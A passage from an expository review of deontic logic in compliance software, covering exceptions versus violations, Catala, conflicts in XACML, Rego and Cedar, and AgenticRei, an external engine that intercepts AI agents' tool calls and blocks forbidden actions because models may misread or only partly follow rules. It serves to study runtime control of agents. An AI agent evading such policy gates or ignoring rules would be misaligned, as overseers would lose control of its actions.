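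The tool found several places where the company's existing practice would break the new code. The company already knew about some of these. Others were new to its analysts, who accepted them as genuine. The team then corrected the processes and added the new ones that the code required, which resulted in six models. The largest had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and took about 40 seconds to check on a laptop. Each of the others took seconds.

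This is good evidence that a checker with explicit duties can be useful for a real regulation, but weaker evidence that a firm needs one. Nobody ran an LTL tool on the same code for comparison, and Governatori does not say how many breaches Regorous missed or wrongly reported.

Only 2 of the rules involve compensation, so a checker without the ⊗ operator would have lost very little here. Duties that survive a breach are much more common. The code contains 90 distinct duties to get something done, such as acknowledging an emailed complaint within two working days, and Governatori lists only five that lapse once the company has broken them. If the company misses the two-day deadline, it is in breach and still has to acknowledge the complaint. A checker that dropped each duty at its deadline would therefore go wrong far more often than one that couldn't handle compensation. Whether a duty continues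 after its deadline was also the question with Ann's overdue library book.

The privacy act also depends on a permission that affects other duties. The code has nine distinct permissions, but the published figures don't show how many appear in the conditions of another rule, so it's hard to estimate how often Governatori's paradox would arise in practice.

### Too many routes

The 40-second checking time could grow quickly as a model gains choices. If the largest model's eleven two-way choices and one three-way choice are all independent, they allow 2¹¹ × 3 = 6,144 routes, without counting loops. Ten more independent two-way choices would multiply the number of routes by 1,024, and at the same speed per route, the check would take more than eleven hours.

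A checker can't simply merge routes that rejoin in the flow chart, because earlier tasks may have had different effects and later duties can depend on those effects. For example, two customers may reach the same "open account" task, but only one has given proof of identity.

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues report that this difficulty is general. Deciding whether a process has at least one compliant trace is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the input grows. Checking that every trace complies is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult. Both results hold even for structured processes, which have no loops and whose branches are properly nested. Software can verify that the flow chart of such a process is well formed in time proportional to the chart's size, so the difficulty comes from adding the regulation. Restricting a checker to structured processes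 would also exclude many real ones. In one collection of 604 reference models from the software company SAP, 406 were structured.

LTL has a similar problem. According to Alechina and colleagues, the time needed to check a formula grows in proportion to the size of the system but exponentially with the length of the formula. Long rules are therefore the main cause of slow checks, although a process with many parallel tasks becomes a very large system once a program lists all its possible states.

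This difficulty arises from the number of ways a process can unfold and from duties that depend on earlier events. None of it is due to deontic paradoxes, so an engineer who avoids deontic logic will still face it. These results also describe the worst case, and the telephone company's processes were manageable.

### More recent comparisons

The survey by Hashmi and colleagues found that fewer new approaches were appearing, which prompted the question in its title. They answered that plenty remained to be done, including better handling of violations and of laws that change.

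A later comparison, *Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages for Modelling Regulatory Compliance Requirements* (Zasada, Hashmi and colleagues, 2023), tested whether seven languages could express nine requirements for a realistic process from the finance industry. The requirements concerned data, time, staff and the order of tasks, and the test also included compensation for a breach. CRL, DMQL, eCRG and PCL (a rule language with the ⊗ operator) could express all nine. BPMN-Q, Declare and PENELOPE each lacked a formula for two.

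More than one research group therefore now works on compensation. But being able to express compensation in a formula does not guarantee a correct compliance check. Governatori's N1 expresses it, and the encoding still passes a firm that should fail. The privacy act would be a harder test, because it also requires the language to distinguish a compensated breach from a permitted action.

The languages also differ greatly in how much an analyst has to write. Zasada and colleagues measured this effort with a software engineering metric based on the number and variety of symbols. For the ninth requirement, PCL needed two rules that scored 12 and 17, while the diagram in eCRG, a graphical language, scored more than 3,200. The metric doesn't cover the work of interpreting the law, which Zasada and colleagues say still takes considerable human time and effort.

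Many organisations now store records in RDF, a standard format for linked data on the web. According to *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), only a few automated legal reasoners can read RDF directly. The others need the data translated first, which takes too long to be practical for very large collections.

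## Exceptions to rules and how they differ from violations

In Governatori's privacy act, a court order is an exception to the ban on collecting personal data, so the ban doesn't apply and the collection is lawful. Destroying the data unread only excuses a collection that was still illegal.

### A fence by the sea

The holiday-cottage rules behind the white-fence example also contain an exception. Van der Torre takes them from Prakken and Sergot, who say the rules are genuine. There must be no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. An owner by the sea can therefore put up a fence without breaking a rule, while an inland owner who does so breaks the ban.

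In van der Torre's terms, being by the sea *cancels* the ban on fences. A cancelled duty has no force, so nobody can breach it. Building a fence inland only *overshadows* the ban, which is still in force, so the fence breaches it.

A record that contains only "fence" doesn't show which of these has happened. In van der Torre's commercial example, customers must normally pay for goods on delivery, but regular customers may have some credit. When a customer hasn't paid on delivery, the seller's software has to work out whether the customer broke the rule or was exempt from it.

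A program can mistake an exception for a violation, or the reverse. The table is based on Hatschka and colleagues' assumption that a fence by the sea may be any colour.

| Cottage | Fence | Correct report | Report if the program ignores the exception | Report if it applies the exception everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | None | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Inland | Brown | Ban and colour rule broken | Ban and colour rule broken | No breach |
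| By the sea | Brown | No breach | Ban and colour rule broken | No breach |

A system that ignores the exception raises false alarms, which may lead an owner to take down a lawful fence. If it applies the exception too widely, it misses breaches and every duty that depends on them. For example, it doesn't tell the inland owner to paint the fence. Similarly, a seller whose software mistakes a late payer for a credit customer sends no reminder and charges no interest.

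### Normal situations and good situations

Ranking outcomes from best to worst was enough for the white fence, but it can't represent the exception for owners by the sea. If having no fence is always better than having one, an owner by the sea does worse by building one. Van der Torre therefore adds a second ranking, which orders situations by how normal they are.

Van der Torre and Tan (2013) explain the idea in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* using a cliff instead of the sea. There *should* be a fence next to a cliff, which is stronger than saying that there may be one.

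| Situation | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: no cliff | No fence | Fence |
| Exceptional: a cliff | Fence | No fence |

The rows rank situations by how normal they are, and the columns by how good they are. To find violations, van der Torre and Tan also separate what the owner decides, such as whether to have a fence, from what the owner can't change, such as the cliff. Roughly, the owner has violated a rule if they could have chosen a better situation that is at least as normal and has the same unchangeable facts.

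If there is a fence and no cliff, the fence is a violation, because having no fence would be better and just as normal, and there would still be no cliff. If there is a fence next to a cliff, the only alternative with the same cliff is to have no fence, which is worse, so the owner has done nothing wrong. Because the program holds the cliff fixed, it doesn't count the landscape as the owner's violation.

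When the program doesn't know whether there is a cliff, Van der Torre and Tan assume a violation unless a more specific rule overrides the ban in the known circumstances. They argue that offenders should have as few chances as possible to excuse their behaviour as exceptional. This works like a burden of proof, which some legal programming languages handle directly. According to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), the language PROLEG gives conclusions a default value when there is no evidence, and its designers use it for questions about burdens of proof.

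Hatschka and colleagues make the same assumption in answer set programming. Their template for a rule with an exception contains the condition "not Exception", which holds whenever nothing in the program establishes the exception. If a council's database lacks the locations of 50 seaside cottages with fences, the program will report 50 breaches. That may be acceptable if an official reads the report and can ask the owners, but it is much less acceptable if the program sends out fines.

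People can bring about some exceptions themselves. In another version of van der Torre's example, an owner who has a dog is allowed a fence. Getting a dog breaks no rule, so an owner who wants a fence can get a dog. He contrasts this with someone who has promised to go to a birthday party but doesn't want to go. She leaves her coffee machine on, and when the party starts she has to rush home to prevent a disaster. Preventing the disaster outweighs her promise but doesn't cancel it, and she was already at fault for leaving the machine on. A program that treats both cases as exceptions would let people escape their duties by creating emergencies.

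### More specific rules that are not exceptions

When two rules conflict, many systems treat the more specific one as an exception to the other. "A cottage next to a cliff should have a fence" is more specific than "there should be no fence", so it overrides the ban.

But the principle also applies to the rule that any fence must be white. That rule is more specific than the ban because it covers only cottages with fences. It also conflicts with the ban, because a white fence is a fence. A program that follows the principle will therefore cancel the ban as soon as anyone builds a fence. Van der Torre points out that nobody could then violate the ban, which is absurd.

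He considers a repair that tests whether someone could obey the general rule while the condition of the specific rule holds. A cottage can be next to a cliff and have no fence, so the cliff rule can be an exception. The colour rule applies only if the cottage has a fence, which already breaks the ban, so it can't be an exception and must be a contrary-to-duty obligation.

This test takes little computation, and an engineer could run it on every pair of conflicting rules. But Van der Torre calls the repair ad hoc, and it fails on another of his examples. An agent must not tell a secret to Reagan and must not tell it to Gorbachev, but if he tells either of them, he must tell the other.

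Telling Gorbachev is compatible with not telling Reagan, so under the test "if you tell Gorbachev, tell Reagan" can count as an exception to the ban on telling Reagan. The same reasoning works with the names swapped. On this reading, an agent who tells both men has broken no rule. Van der Torre rejects it because he holds that breaking a duty can't by itself cancel that duty.

The rule "if you tell Gorbachev, tell Reagan" looks like an exception to the ban on telling Reagan, but it is a contrary-to-duty obligation with respect to the ban on telling Gorbachev. To represent this example, a database has to record how each pair of rules is related, because labeling each rule as either "exception" or "remedial" can't capture both relations.

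### How a program evaluates a rule with exceptions

Programmers can avoid much of this guesswork by stating which rule is an exception to which. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language built around this idea for laws that amount to calculations, such as taxes and benefits. The programmer writes a general case and then attaches exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own.

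Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, use a simplified income tax to show how this works. The general rate is 20%. Households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. To find a household's rate, the program does the following:

1. It evaluates every exception.
2. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its rate and ignores the general case.
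3. If no exception applies, it checks the condition of the general case and uses the general rate if that condition holds. Here the condition always holds.
4. If two or more exceptions apply, it reports a conflict and stops.

| Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | None | $6,000 (20%) |
| $30,000 | 3 | Large household | $4,500 (15%) |
| $9,000 | 1 | Low income | $900 (10%) |
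| $9,000 | 3 | Both | Conflict |

The program reports a conflict even if both exceptions give the same rate. This is useful because two rates that agree this year may differ after the next budget, and the law still wouldn't determine which one applies.

The conflict in the last row arises because the rules don't settle what a large household on a low income should pay, not because of a coding mistake. Goutagny and colleagues say a lawyer, not a programmer, should decide. If the lawyer thinks ambiguities should favour the taxpayer, the programmer resolves the conflict by giving the 10% rule priority.

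*Programming Languages and Law* describes another language, s(LAW), that handles ambiguity and official discretion by producing an answer for each way of resolving the question instead of stopping. That seems more useful to an adviser who wants to know what a client might owe. A payroll system needs one number, so stopping and calling a human is safer.

Conflicts of this kind also occur in real law. Catala's largest program covers French housing benefits, which have special provisions for people who share a flat and for people who rent a single bedroom. If someone shares a bedroom with flatmates, the provisions conflict. Merigoux found this conflict by hand while writing the program, and Goutagny and colleagues' testing tool later detected it automatically. The public administrations concerned thought the case unlikely and gave no interpretation, so the conflict remains.

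### Writing "unless" by hand

A programmer can write an exception without a special language by adding "unless" to a rule. This is easy for the fence rule, which becomes "there must be no fence unless the cottage is by the sea."

An exception to one rule may affect other rules too. Hatschka and colleagues found that they had to add the exception for fences by the sea to the colour rule as well as to the ban on fences. Otherwise their program would have required a lawful fence by the sea to be white. The English sentences don't mention this second change, so a programmer has to notice that it is needed.

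The number of additions also grows quickly. If the low-income rate takes priority, the tax rules become:

- 20%, unless income is $10,000 or less, and unless there are three or more children.
- 15% for three or more children, unless income is $10,000 or less.
- 10% if income is $10,000 or less.

Two exceptions need three "unless" clauses. With ten exceptions in a strict order of priority, the general rule needs ten clauses, the weakest exception needs nine, and so on, for a total of 55. In Catala, the programmer links each exception to the one rule it overrides, which takes ten links. If parliament adds an exception that outranks all the others, the programmer adds one link instead of editing the general rule and all ten exceptions.

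An ordinary if–else chain avoids the repetition: if income is low, use 10%; else if there are three children, use 15%; else use 20%. For three rules on one page, this is probably the best solution. But the chain always returns a rate, so it hides cases where the law is unclear. A household with three children and a low income is taxed at 10% only because that line comes first, and swapping the first two lines would raise its tax by half.

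The chain also has to start with the strongest exception and end with the general case, whereas laws usually do the opposite. Merigoux and colleagues use the US tax code's section on home sales as their main example. The section first excludes the whole gain from taxable income. The next subsection caps the exclusion at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and withdraws the exclusion from anyone who has used it for another sale in the previous two years. In other cases, the general rule and its exceptions are in different legal codes. A programmer who rearranges these provisions into one chain is interpreting the law, and a lawyer will find it hard to check the result against the text.

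Catala keeps the order of the law by placing each piece of code directly under the paragraph it translates. That makes the code easier to check, but encoding the law is still slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15% of the section on home sales.

### A missed exception in France

Merigoux and colleagues also document a real error of this kind. They wrote the French family benefits in Catala and compared their program with OpenFisca, the open-source project that contains the code of an official benefits simulator. Family benefits are lower for households above an income cap. Under one article of the Social Security Code, the cap doesn't apply to families with one child in the overseas territories. OpenFisca had left out this exception and corrected the error after Merigoux and colleagues reported it.

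The practical harm was probably limited. A simulator estimates what people will receive, and the error affected only one-child families overseas with incomes above the cap. But Merigoux and colleagues found no differences when they tested the two programs against each other on sample households. They discovered the omission only by reading the code.

A forgotten exception is hard to find because the program applies the general rule and returns a plausible number. The same would happen in Catala, which stops when two exceptions clash but cannot detect an exception that nobody wrote down.

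Automatic testing has the same limit. Goutagny and colleagues' tool explores the paths through a Catala program and looks for inputs that make it fail. They planted 20 faults in the housing benefits program, and the tool found all of them, in 0.55 seconds on average. These faults made the program stop, either because two exceptions clashed or because no rule covered the case. If an exception is missing but a general rule still covers the case, as happened in OpenFisca, the program gives a wrong answer without stopping, and somebody who knows the law has to notice the error. The tool can help by producing sample cases with round numbers for lawyers to check.

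Larger failures are harder to trace to a particular missed exception. Goutagny and colleagues cite Phoenix, the Canadian payroll system that caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants, and Louvois, which paid French soldiers wrongly for years. They argue that the way law is structured into general cases and exceptions is a core difficulty for such systems, but they don't trace either failure to a specific exception. The opposite error, in which a deployed program mistakes a violation for an exception and excuses it, seems to have no documented case as clear as the one in OpenFisca.

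The evidence for Catala comes from a web simulator and tests, not from an agency that uses it to pay benefits. That evidence also covers only how to handle exceptions. Like the British Nationality Act program, Catala works with definitions, so it never has to distinguish exceptions from violations.

### 443 rules from a university

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) has the opposite gap. It translated the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology into checks that a program can run on the institute's records. The software found 443 rules in 1,663 sentences: 308 obligations, 75 permissions and 60 prohibitions. A small language model classified the rules and turned them into formulas, and a fixed template turned most of the formulas into checks.

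The formulas use SDL's operators, and Kaewsawee and colleagues adopt its axioms. But the template uses each operator only to choose the type of check, and the software never derives one duty from another. The paradoxes therefore can't affect its output, which supports the view that working systems don't compute SDL's consequences.

Exceptions do cause difficulty. One policy allows the Registrar to waive a course prerequisite in cases of documented hardship. The software records when one rule overrides another, and it recorded 12 such overrides in the whole set. However, the checks don't use these records, and Kaewsawee and colleagues leave reasoning with them to future work. If a student enrols with a waiver, the prerequisite check will presumably still report a violation.

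Misread permissions can also hide exceptions, because many exceptions are written as permissions, such as "the Registrar may" or "there may be a fence". The language model labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. When the permission is an exception, this error turns a rule meant to release somebody from a duty into a duty.

The main theoretical result of *PolicyKG* concerns a different question, whether policy rules need higher-order logic. First-order logic can express statements about all students or some courses, while higher-order logic can also generalise about properties and rules. Kaewsawee and colleagues searched all 443 rules for signs of this need, and one of the researchers read the 92 rules that the software had failed to turn into formulas. They found no rule that needed higher-order logic. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.67% of rules in policies like these need it.

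The audit's result is not evidence that real policies are too simple to cause deontic paradoxes. Chisholm's paradox needs only four sentences of propositional logic and the operator O, which is much less than first-order logic. All 443 rules could be part of contrary-to-duty structures and the audit would still find nothing.

The 12 override relations don't measure this either. Kaewsawee and colleagues mention contrary-to-duty obligations and waiver clauses together as kinds of conditional exception and don't count them separately, so some of the 12 could be remedial duties that the software recorded as exceptions.

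There is little other evidence about how common such duties are. Van der Torre quotes a 1994 study by Smith, who looked through law books and court reports and concluded that contrary-to-duty constructions are "by no means exceptional". But she had trouble finding clearly worded examples of duties that apply while another duty remains unfulfilled. Those she found mostly required people to tell the other party that they had failed to do something. For example, under the United Nations convention on the sale of goods, a party that can't perform must notify the other party, and is liable for damages if the notice doesn't arrive within a reasonable time. Van der Torre explains that a law's structure is often not apparent from its wording. If he is right, a search for key phrases will undercount these duties, and somebody would have to read the 443 rules in pairs to count them.

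## Conflicts between rules in policy engines

When two exceptions conflict, a Catala program can stop and leave the question to a lawyer. A policy engine must resolve conflicts immediately, because someone is waiting to perform the action it will allow or deny. SDL can't be used to resolve them, because once two obligations conflict, any conclusion can be derived.

### From two obligations to all of them

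Robaldo and Pozzato, in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, describe a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside. One rule requires you to leave because of the fire, and another requires you to stay because of the storm. Let l stand for "you leave the building" and q for any other sentence, such as "you delete the customer database".

1. Ol (premise)
2. O¬l (premise)
3. O(l → (¬l → q)) (by necessitation)
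4. O(¬l → q) (from 1 and 3, by K)
5. Oq (from 2 and 4, by K)

Line 3 holds because l → (¬l → q) is a logical truth. Since l and ¬l are never true together, anything follows from the pair. It follows at line 5 that you ought to delete the database. The same proof works for any q, which is called deontic explosion.

The proof doesn't use axiom D. With D, lines 1 and 2 contradict each other, so every sentence follows, including false statements of fact. Without D, a world may have no ideal alternatives. That is the case here because you can't both leave and stay. Any sentence is then trivially true in all the ideal alternatives.

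A conflict between a ban and a permission is even worse for SDL. If e stands for "Maya exports the data", the ban is O¬e and the permission is defined as ¬O¬e. These formulas contradict each other, and no change to D, K or necessitation removes the conflict.

Policy engines avoid the explosion because they only check which rules apply and combine their effects. In XACML, a standard policy language from the industry body OASIS, each rule has a condition and an effect, either "Permit" or "Deny". When several rules apply to a request, a "combining algorithm" reduces their effects to one. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) requires the engine to return exactly one decision: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. The engine never uses "export is permitted" and "export is forbidden" as premises for a conclusion about the customer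 database.

Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, has a milder problem. If two rules give the same variable different values, evaluation stops with an error. Open Policy Agent's *eval_conflict_error* illustrates this with a hypothetical policy that takes a user's first name both from its own field and from the start of the full name. The conflict may stay hidden for years, until a user has "Johan" in one field and "John Doe" in the other.

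### One export, three rules

Suppose that three rules apply to data exports:

- The organisation forbids all exports.
- A project permits its members to export the project's data.
- A regulator's waiver permits its holder to export data despite the ban.

The organisation's ban outranks the project's permission, and the waiver outranks the ban. Maya, a project member, asks to export the project's data. The engine should allow the export if she has a waiver and deny it otherwise. The table shows what the common methods do in each case.

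| Method | Maya has no waiver | Maya has a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Denial wins | Deny | Deny (wrong) |
| Permission wins | Allow (wrong) | Allow |
| First match, in the order ban, waiver, project | Deny | Deny (wrong) |
| First match, in the order waiver, ban, project | Deny | Allow |
| Highest number wins: waiver 3, ban 2, project 1 | Deny | Allow |
| Declared precedence: waiver over ban, ban over project | Deny | Allow |

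Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon uses, denies a request if any "forbid" policy matches it, even if a "permit" policy also matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if a "permit" policy matches and denies it if none does. According to Cedar's documentation, this makes bans easier to understand because no permission added later can weaken them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has used automated reasoning to prove that the engine behaves this way and that the order of the policies doesn't matter.

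Adding the waiver as a new permission therefore has no effect in Cedar. The author has to edit the export ban itself, using Cedar's `unless` clause to exempt requesters who have a waiver. The engine then gives the right answer in both cases, but whoever issues waivers depends on the ban's author to add the exception.

The "unless" clause can also go wrong. Suppose it checks whether the waiver in the request comes from the regulator, and Maya's request has no waiver field. Reading the missing field causes an error, and Cedar skips any policy that causes one, so it ignores the ban. The project's permission still matches, and Maya can export the data. The policy writer can prevent this by first testing whether the field exists. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error, but then one faulty policy added to a hundred good ones could shut down an application. They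 chose to skip the faulty policy and report the error. An application that reads the report can then refuse the request.

First match gives the right answers in only one of the six possible orders, with the waiver first, the ban second and the project's permission last. Open Policy Agent's *Orderly versus Disorderly Policies* describes the trade-offs of relying on order. In an emergency, an administrator can block all exports by adding one line at the top, without reading the rest. But if two departments each have an ordered list, there is no neutral way to merge them, since whichever list comes first wins every conflict. A reader also has to understand the first 999 rules to know what the thousandth does.

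Priority numbers have the same difficulty when several departments assign them, because each department can give its own rules a higher number. Systems also differ on whether higher or lower numbers take priority. Higher levels do in the answer set programs of Hatschka and colleagues, whereas lower numbers do in the commercial policy management tool covered by Styra's *Envoy Conflict Resolution*. If somebody copied the numbers from the table into an engine where the lowest number takes priority, Maya could export the data without a waiver.

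With declared precedence, the policy writer states which rule beats which, without having to fit unrelated rules into one list. This settles conflicts only between the declared pairs. If the writer declares that the waiver beats the ban but forgets to rank the ban against the project rule, Maya's request without a waiver has no answer, and the engine needs a fallback such as denial. The declarations also mustn't form a circle.

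XACML and Rego can both reproduce this precedence. In XACML, a policy author can combine the ban and the project's permission so that denial wins, then combine the result with the waiver so that permission wins. In Rego, "allow" and "deny" have no built-in meaning, and Open Policy Agent's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells policy authors to write the precedence themselves. For Maya, the rule would authorise an export if there is a waiver, or if the project allows it and the organisation doesn't deny it.

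The XACML method "only-one-applicable" does not settle conflicts. Its decision is Indeterminate if more than one policy applies, and access then depends on the program that enforces the decision. OASIS defines a "deny-biased" version of this program, which refuses access unless the decision is Permit, and a "permit-biased" version, which grants access unless the decision is Deny. With the permit-biased version, the conflict between the rules lets Maya export the data without a waiver. ITU-T's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) still lists "only-one-applicable", but OASIS removed it from its draft of version 4.0 later the same year.

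Similar methods now control AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending files or making payments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies Cedar's fixed rule to the tools that agents call. Rules in Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* can allow, deny, audit or block an action, and the engine can pass the decision to Rego or Cedar. Code from the same toolkit, documented on docs.rs, uses first match by default and allows every action until someone loads rules.

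### When refusing breaks the rules

Denial is a safe answer to Maya's request because nobody breaks a permission by not using it. Robaldo and Pozzato take this point from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's classification of conflicts. If one norm forbids leaving a building and another permits it, the conflict is "unilateral" because leaving breaks the ban but staying inside breaks neither norm. So if an engine wrongly refuses Maya's export, the refusal delays her but doesn't make her break any of these three rules.

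But if the regulator *orders* the export instead of permitting it, an engine that blocks the export follows the organisation's rule and violates the order.

Blocking is worst when both norms require an act. In another of Kelsen's categories, as Robaldo and Pozzato present it, one norm requires you to pay in cash and another by card. Either payment breaks only one duty, but if an engine follows the rule "when in doubt, deny" and blocks both payments because each conflicts with a norm, it leaves both duties unmet.

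Facts can create such conflicts between rules that look compatible. In another example, drivers must pay £3 at the parking meter, and the meter in Sketty, a part of Swansea, takes only cash. Suppose the government then bans cash payments. The two rules don't conflict as worded, but anyone who parks in Sketty now has to break one of them. Robaldo and Pozzato suggest that such a driver perhaps shouldn't face a sanction, and they want software to report conflicts so that legislators can remove them. An engine that silently applies one rule over the other hides the conflict from legislators.

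This weakness rarely appears in access control, because many duties there apply only if access is granted. Suppose one rule requires the gate to notify the customer of every export, and another requires it to keep exports secret. The gate can't do both, so under XACML it must refuse the export, and then neither duty applies.

But duties can also be attached to a denial. A company may want its gate to alert the security team whenever it denies somebody access. OASIS states that a permit-biased gate shall deny access only if it can carry out the duties attached to the denial, and that all other decisions result in access. Read literally, this requires the gate to let the person in if the alert system is down.

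When a duty that doesn't depend on access, such as paying for parking, conflicts with another duty, the program must be able to choose the less serious breach. Hatschka and colleagues encode a case they call Plato's dilemma, in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and your child has an emergency. They give the duty to help the child a higher level than the duty to meet the friend, and state as a fact that you can't do both. The solver returns one best solution, in which you ought to help the child.

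### AgenticRei

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) claims in its abstract that the policy languages XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permission and prohibition. The system it proposes, AgenticRei, adds duties that follow from a permitted action, waivers that release an agent from a duty, and a way to declare which rule takes precedence when rules conflict.

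AgenticRei sits between an AI agent and its tools, and handles every action in three steps:

1. It intercepts the action and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is, and what it affects.
2. A logic engine, separate from the language model, checks this against the rules and returns permit, prohibit or deny by default, along with any duties.
3. The system runs the action or blocks it. If it runs the action, it adds the text of any duty to the result that the agent receives.

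In one example, an agent may install software but must then notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei registers this duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. The duty arises from a permitted action rather than a breach, so it isn't a contrary-to-duty obligation. The alarm is closer to one because it responds to a breach, but the system's own code triggers it.

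Joshi and colleagues built AgenticRei, an external engine, because a language model may misread or only partly follow rules in its instructions. The engine can block a forbidden action whatever the model does, but it can't make the model carry out a duty, such as sending a notification. They acknowledge this limit and rely on deadlines and later audits. An XACML gate gives a stronger guarantee for duties it can perform itself, because it must not grant access unless it can and will perform them.

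In a longer example, an agent is forbidden to make a high-value payment on its own, but approval from the treasury overrides the ban. The approved payment creates a duty to file a report with the US financial authorities within 15 days, and a waiver removes that duty if the recipient is legally exempt. People often use "waiver" for both cases, but the example distinguishes the treasury's approval, which lifts a ban on acting, from the exemption, which lifts a duty to act.

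The published rules don't quite match this description. The only permission in the listing requires treasury approval and doesn't check the amount. Because the system denies whatever no rule permits, the listing on its own blocks every small payment that lacks approval. If the treasury does approve a small payment, the agent has to file a report on it. Another rule and an extra condition would fix both faults, but they show that people can still make simple omissions when writing rules in a more expressive language.

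None of the examples contains two conflicting duties to act. Their declared precedences rank a permission above a ban, or a waiver above a duty. The language could presumably rank one duty above another, but Joshi and colleagues say it lacks a tool for finding conflicts in advance, so somebody would have to notice the conflict first.

### Checking the claim about other engines

The claim in the abstract is wrong about XACML as stated, because the OASIS standard includes an element for obligations. A policy writer can attach one to a permission or a denial. Later in the paper, Joshi and colleagues mention these obligations and make the narrower criticism that XACML treats them as instructions to the enforcing program and doesn't track them over time. This seems fair. XACML can require a gate to log an export as it happens, but the standard leaves the meaning of each obligation to an agreement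 between the policy writer and the enforcing program. If a report is due in 15 days, some other system has to track the deadline. The OASIS draft of version 4.0 keeps obligations, though it merges them with optional advice under the name "notices".

XACML's way of settling conflicts can also lose a duty. Suppose two permissions apply to an export, and only one carries a duty to log it. If permissions override denials, the engine can stop at the first permission it finds, and it returns no duties from rules it hasn't evaluated. The engine permits the export either way, but whether anybody logs it may depend on which permission the engine evaluates first. OASIS recommends methods that evaluate rules in a fixed order where this matters.

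For Rego the claim is misleading, because Rego has no built-in concept of permission or prohibition either. According to Open Policy Agent, a decision can be any structured data, so a policy can return "allow" with a list of duties, which the application then has to track. Joshi and colleagues also state that Open Policy Agent resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads bundles of policies, but Open Policy Agent's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a precedence that the policy's author writes into the policy.

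The claim is right about Cedar, which has only "permit" and "forbid". A policy author can attach a note that an application can read, such as "notify the security officer", but the note doesn't affect Cedar's decisions.

| Engine | How it settles conflicts | How it handles duties |
|---|---|---|
| XACML | The author chooses a method and can nest groups of rules | The enforcing program must carry them out |
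| Rego | The author writes the precedence | A decision can list them as data |
| Cedar | Denial always wins | An application can read notes attached to a policy |
| AgenticRei | The author declares which rule beats which | The system sets deadlines and allows waivers |

Joshi and colleagues also claim that no engine with a flat list of rules can express their version of the export case, in which an agent may export regulated data if it has a credential from a named authority. All three engines can reach the right verdicts for Maya, but AgenticRei puts the precedence in a separate, named entry that a higher authority can control and an auditor can find without reading code. The paper's other reason, that the policy itself names the trusted authority, is weaker because Rego can check a digital signature against a certificate written into the policy, according to Open Policy Agent. AgenticRei's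 prototype only compares the issuer's name and doesn't yet verify signatures.

The evidence for AgenticRei is five worked examples and a speed test. On one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent passing messages between programs. That is fast enough to check every action an agent takes. Joshi and colleagues report no field trial, and they don't measure how often the system makes a wrong decision or how often agents carry out their duties.

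Joshi and colleagues give no case in which a conflict between two rules caused harm. They do describe a failure in deployed financial systems, but it concerns who may change the rules. Firms gradually relax the requirements for human confirmation and raise an agent's limits, until a system that they still supervise as a cautious pilot has the powers of a high-risk one. Putting the limits in a policy would at least leave a record of each change.

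### Traffic rules for an automated car

An automated car cannot resolve a conflict between rules by refusing to act, because traffic rules also govern stopping. Suppose a lorry has broken down in front of the car on a road with a solid centre line. The car must not endanger anyone, cross the line or block the road.

| Option | Endangers someone | Crosses the line | Blocks the road |
|---|---|---|---|
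| Wait behind the lorry | No | No | Yes |
| Pass it when the road is clear | No | Yes | No |
| Pass it as a cyclist approaches | Yes | Yes | No |

Every option breaks a rule, so a program that accepts only plans that break no rules will find none. If the designer ranks safety first, not crossing the line second and not blocking the road last, the car waits as long as the lorry is there. If the designer swaps the last two, the car waits while the cyclist approaches, then passes the lorry when the road is clear, which is probably what most people would want.

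A strict ranking still doesn't reflect how serious each breach is. If the rule against blocking the road outranks the rule against crossing the line, the car would cross the line even to pass a van that will move off in ten seconds. The designer could instead rank safety first and use penalties for the other two rules, say 6 points for crossing the line and 1 point for every ten seconds of blocking the road. The car then crosses only if it expects to wait for more than a minute.

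If the traffic code has an exception for passing a broken-down vehicle, a car that ranks its rules can make the right manoeuvre but would wrongly record a violation.

Rankings become harder to control as the rulebook grows. Hatschka and colleagues give a procedure for turning declared precedences into levels. The program puts every rule that doesn't outrank another at level 2, removes those rules, and repeats the process one level higher until none are left. Suppose the designer has declared that safety outranks blocking the road, that blocking the road outranks the solid line, and that the speed limit outranks keeping up with traffic. The solid line and keeping up with traffic go to level 2, blocking the road and the speed limit to level 3, and safety to level 4. The speed limit now outranks the solid line, although nobody compared them. If the car can get out of a difficult situation only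 by speeding or by crossing the line, it will always cross the line.

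## Agents trained by reward to follow rules

An automated car could learn from penalties in advance instead of weighing them when it meets a broken-down lorry. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a choice of action for every situation, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run.

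Builders have added norms to such agents in three ways:

- A filter works out which actions the norms allow, and the agent takes the one it values most among them.
- A penalty leaves every action open, but lowers the reward during training whenever the agent breaks a norm.
- A shield lets the agent propose an action and refuses it at run time if it would break a norm.

Filters and shields are meant to prevent breaches, while penalties only discourage them. The labels overlap in practice. Hatschka and colleagues, for example, call their filter a shield.

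### A supervisor for Pac-Man

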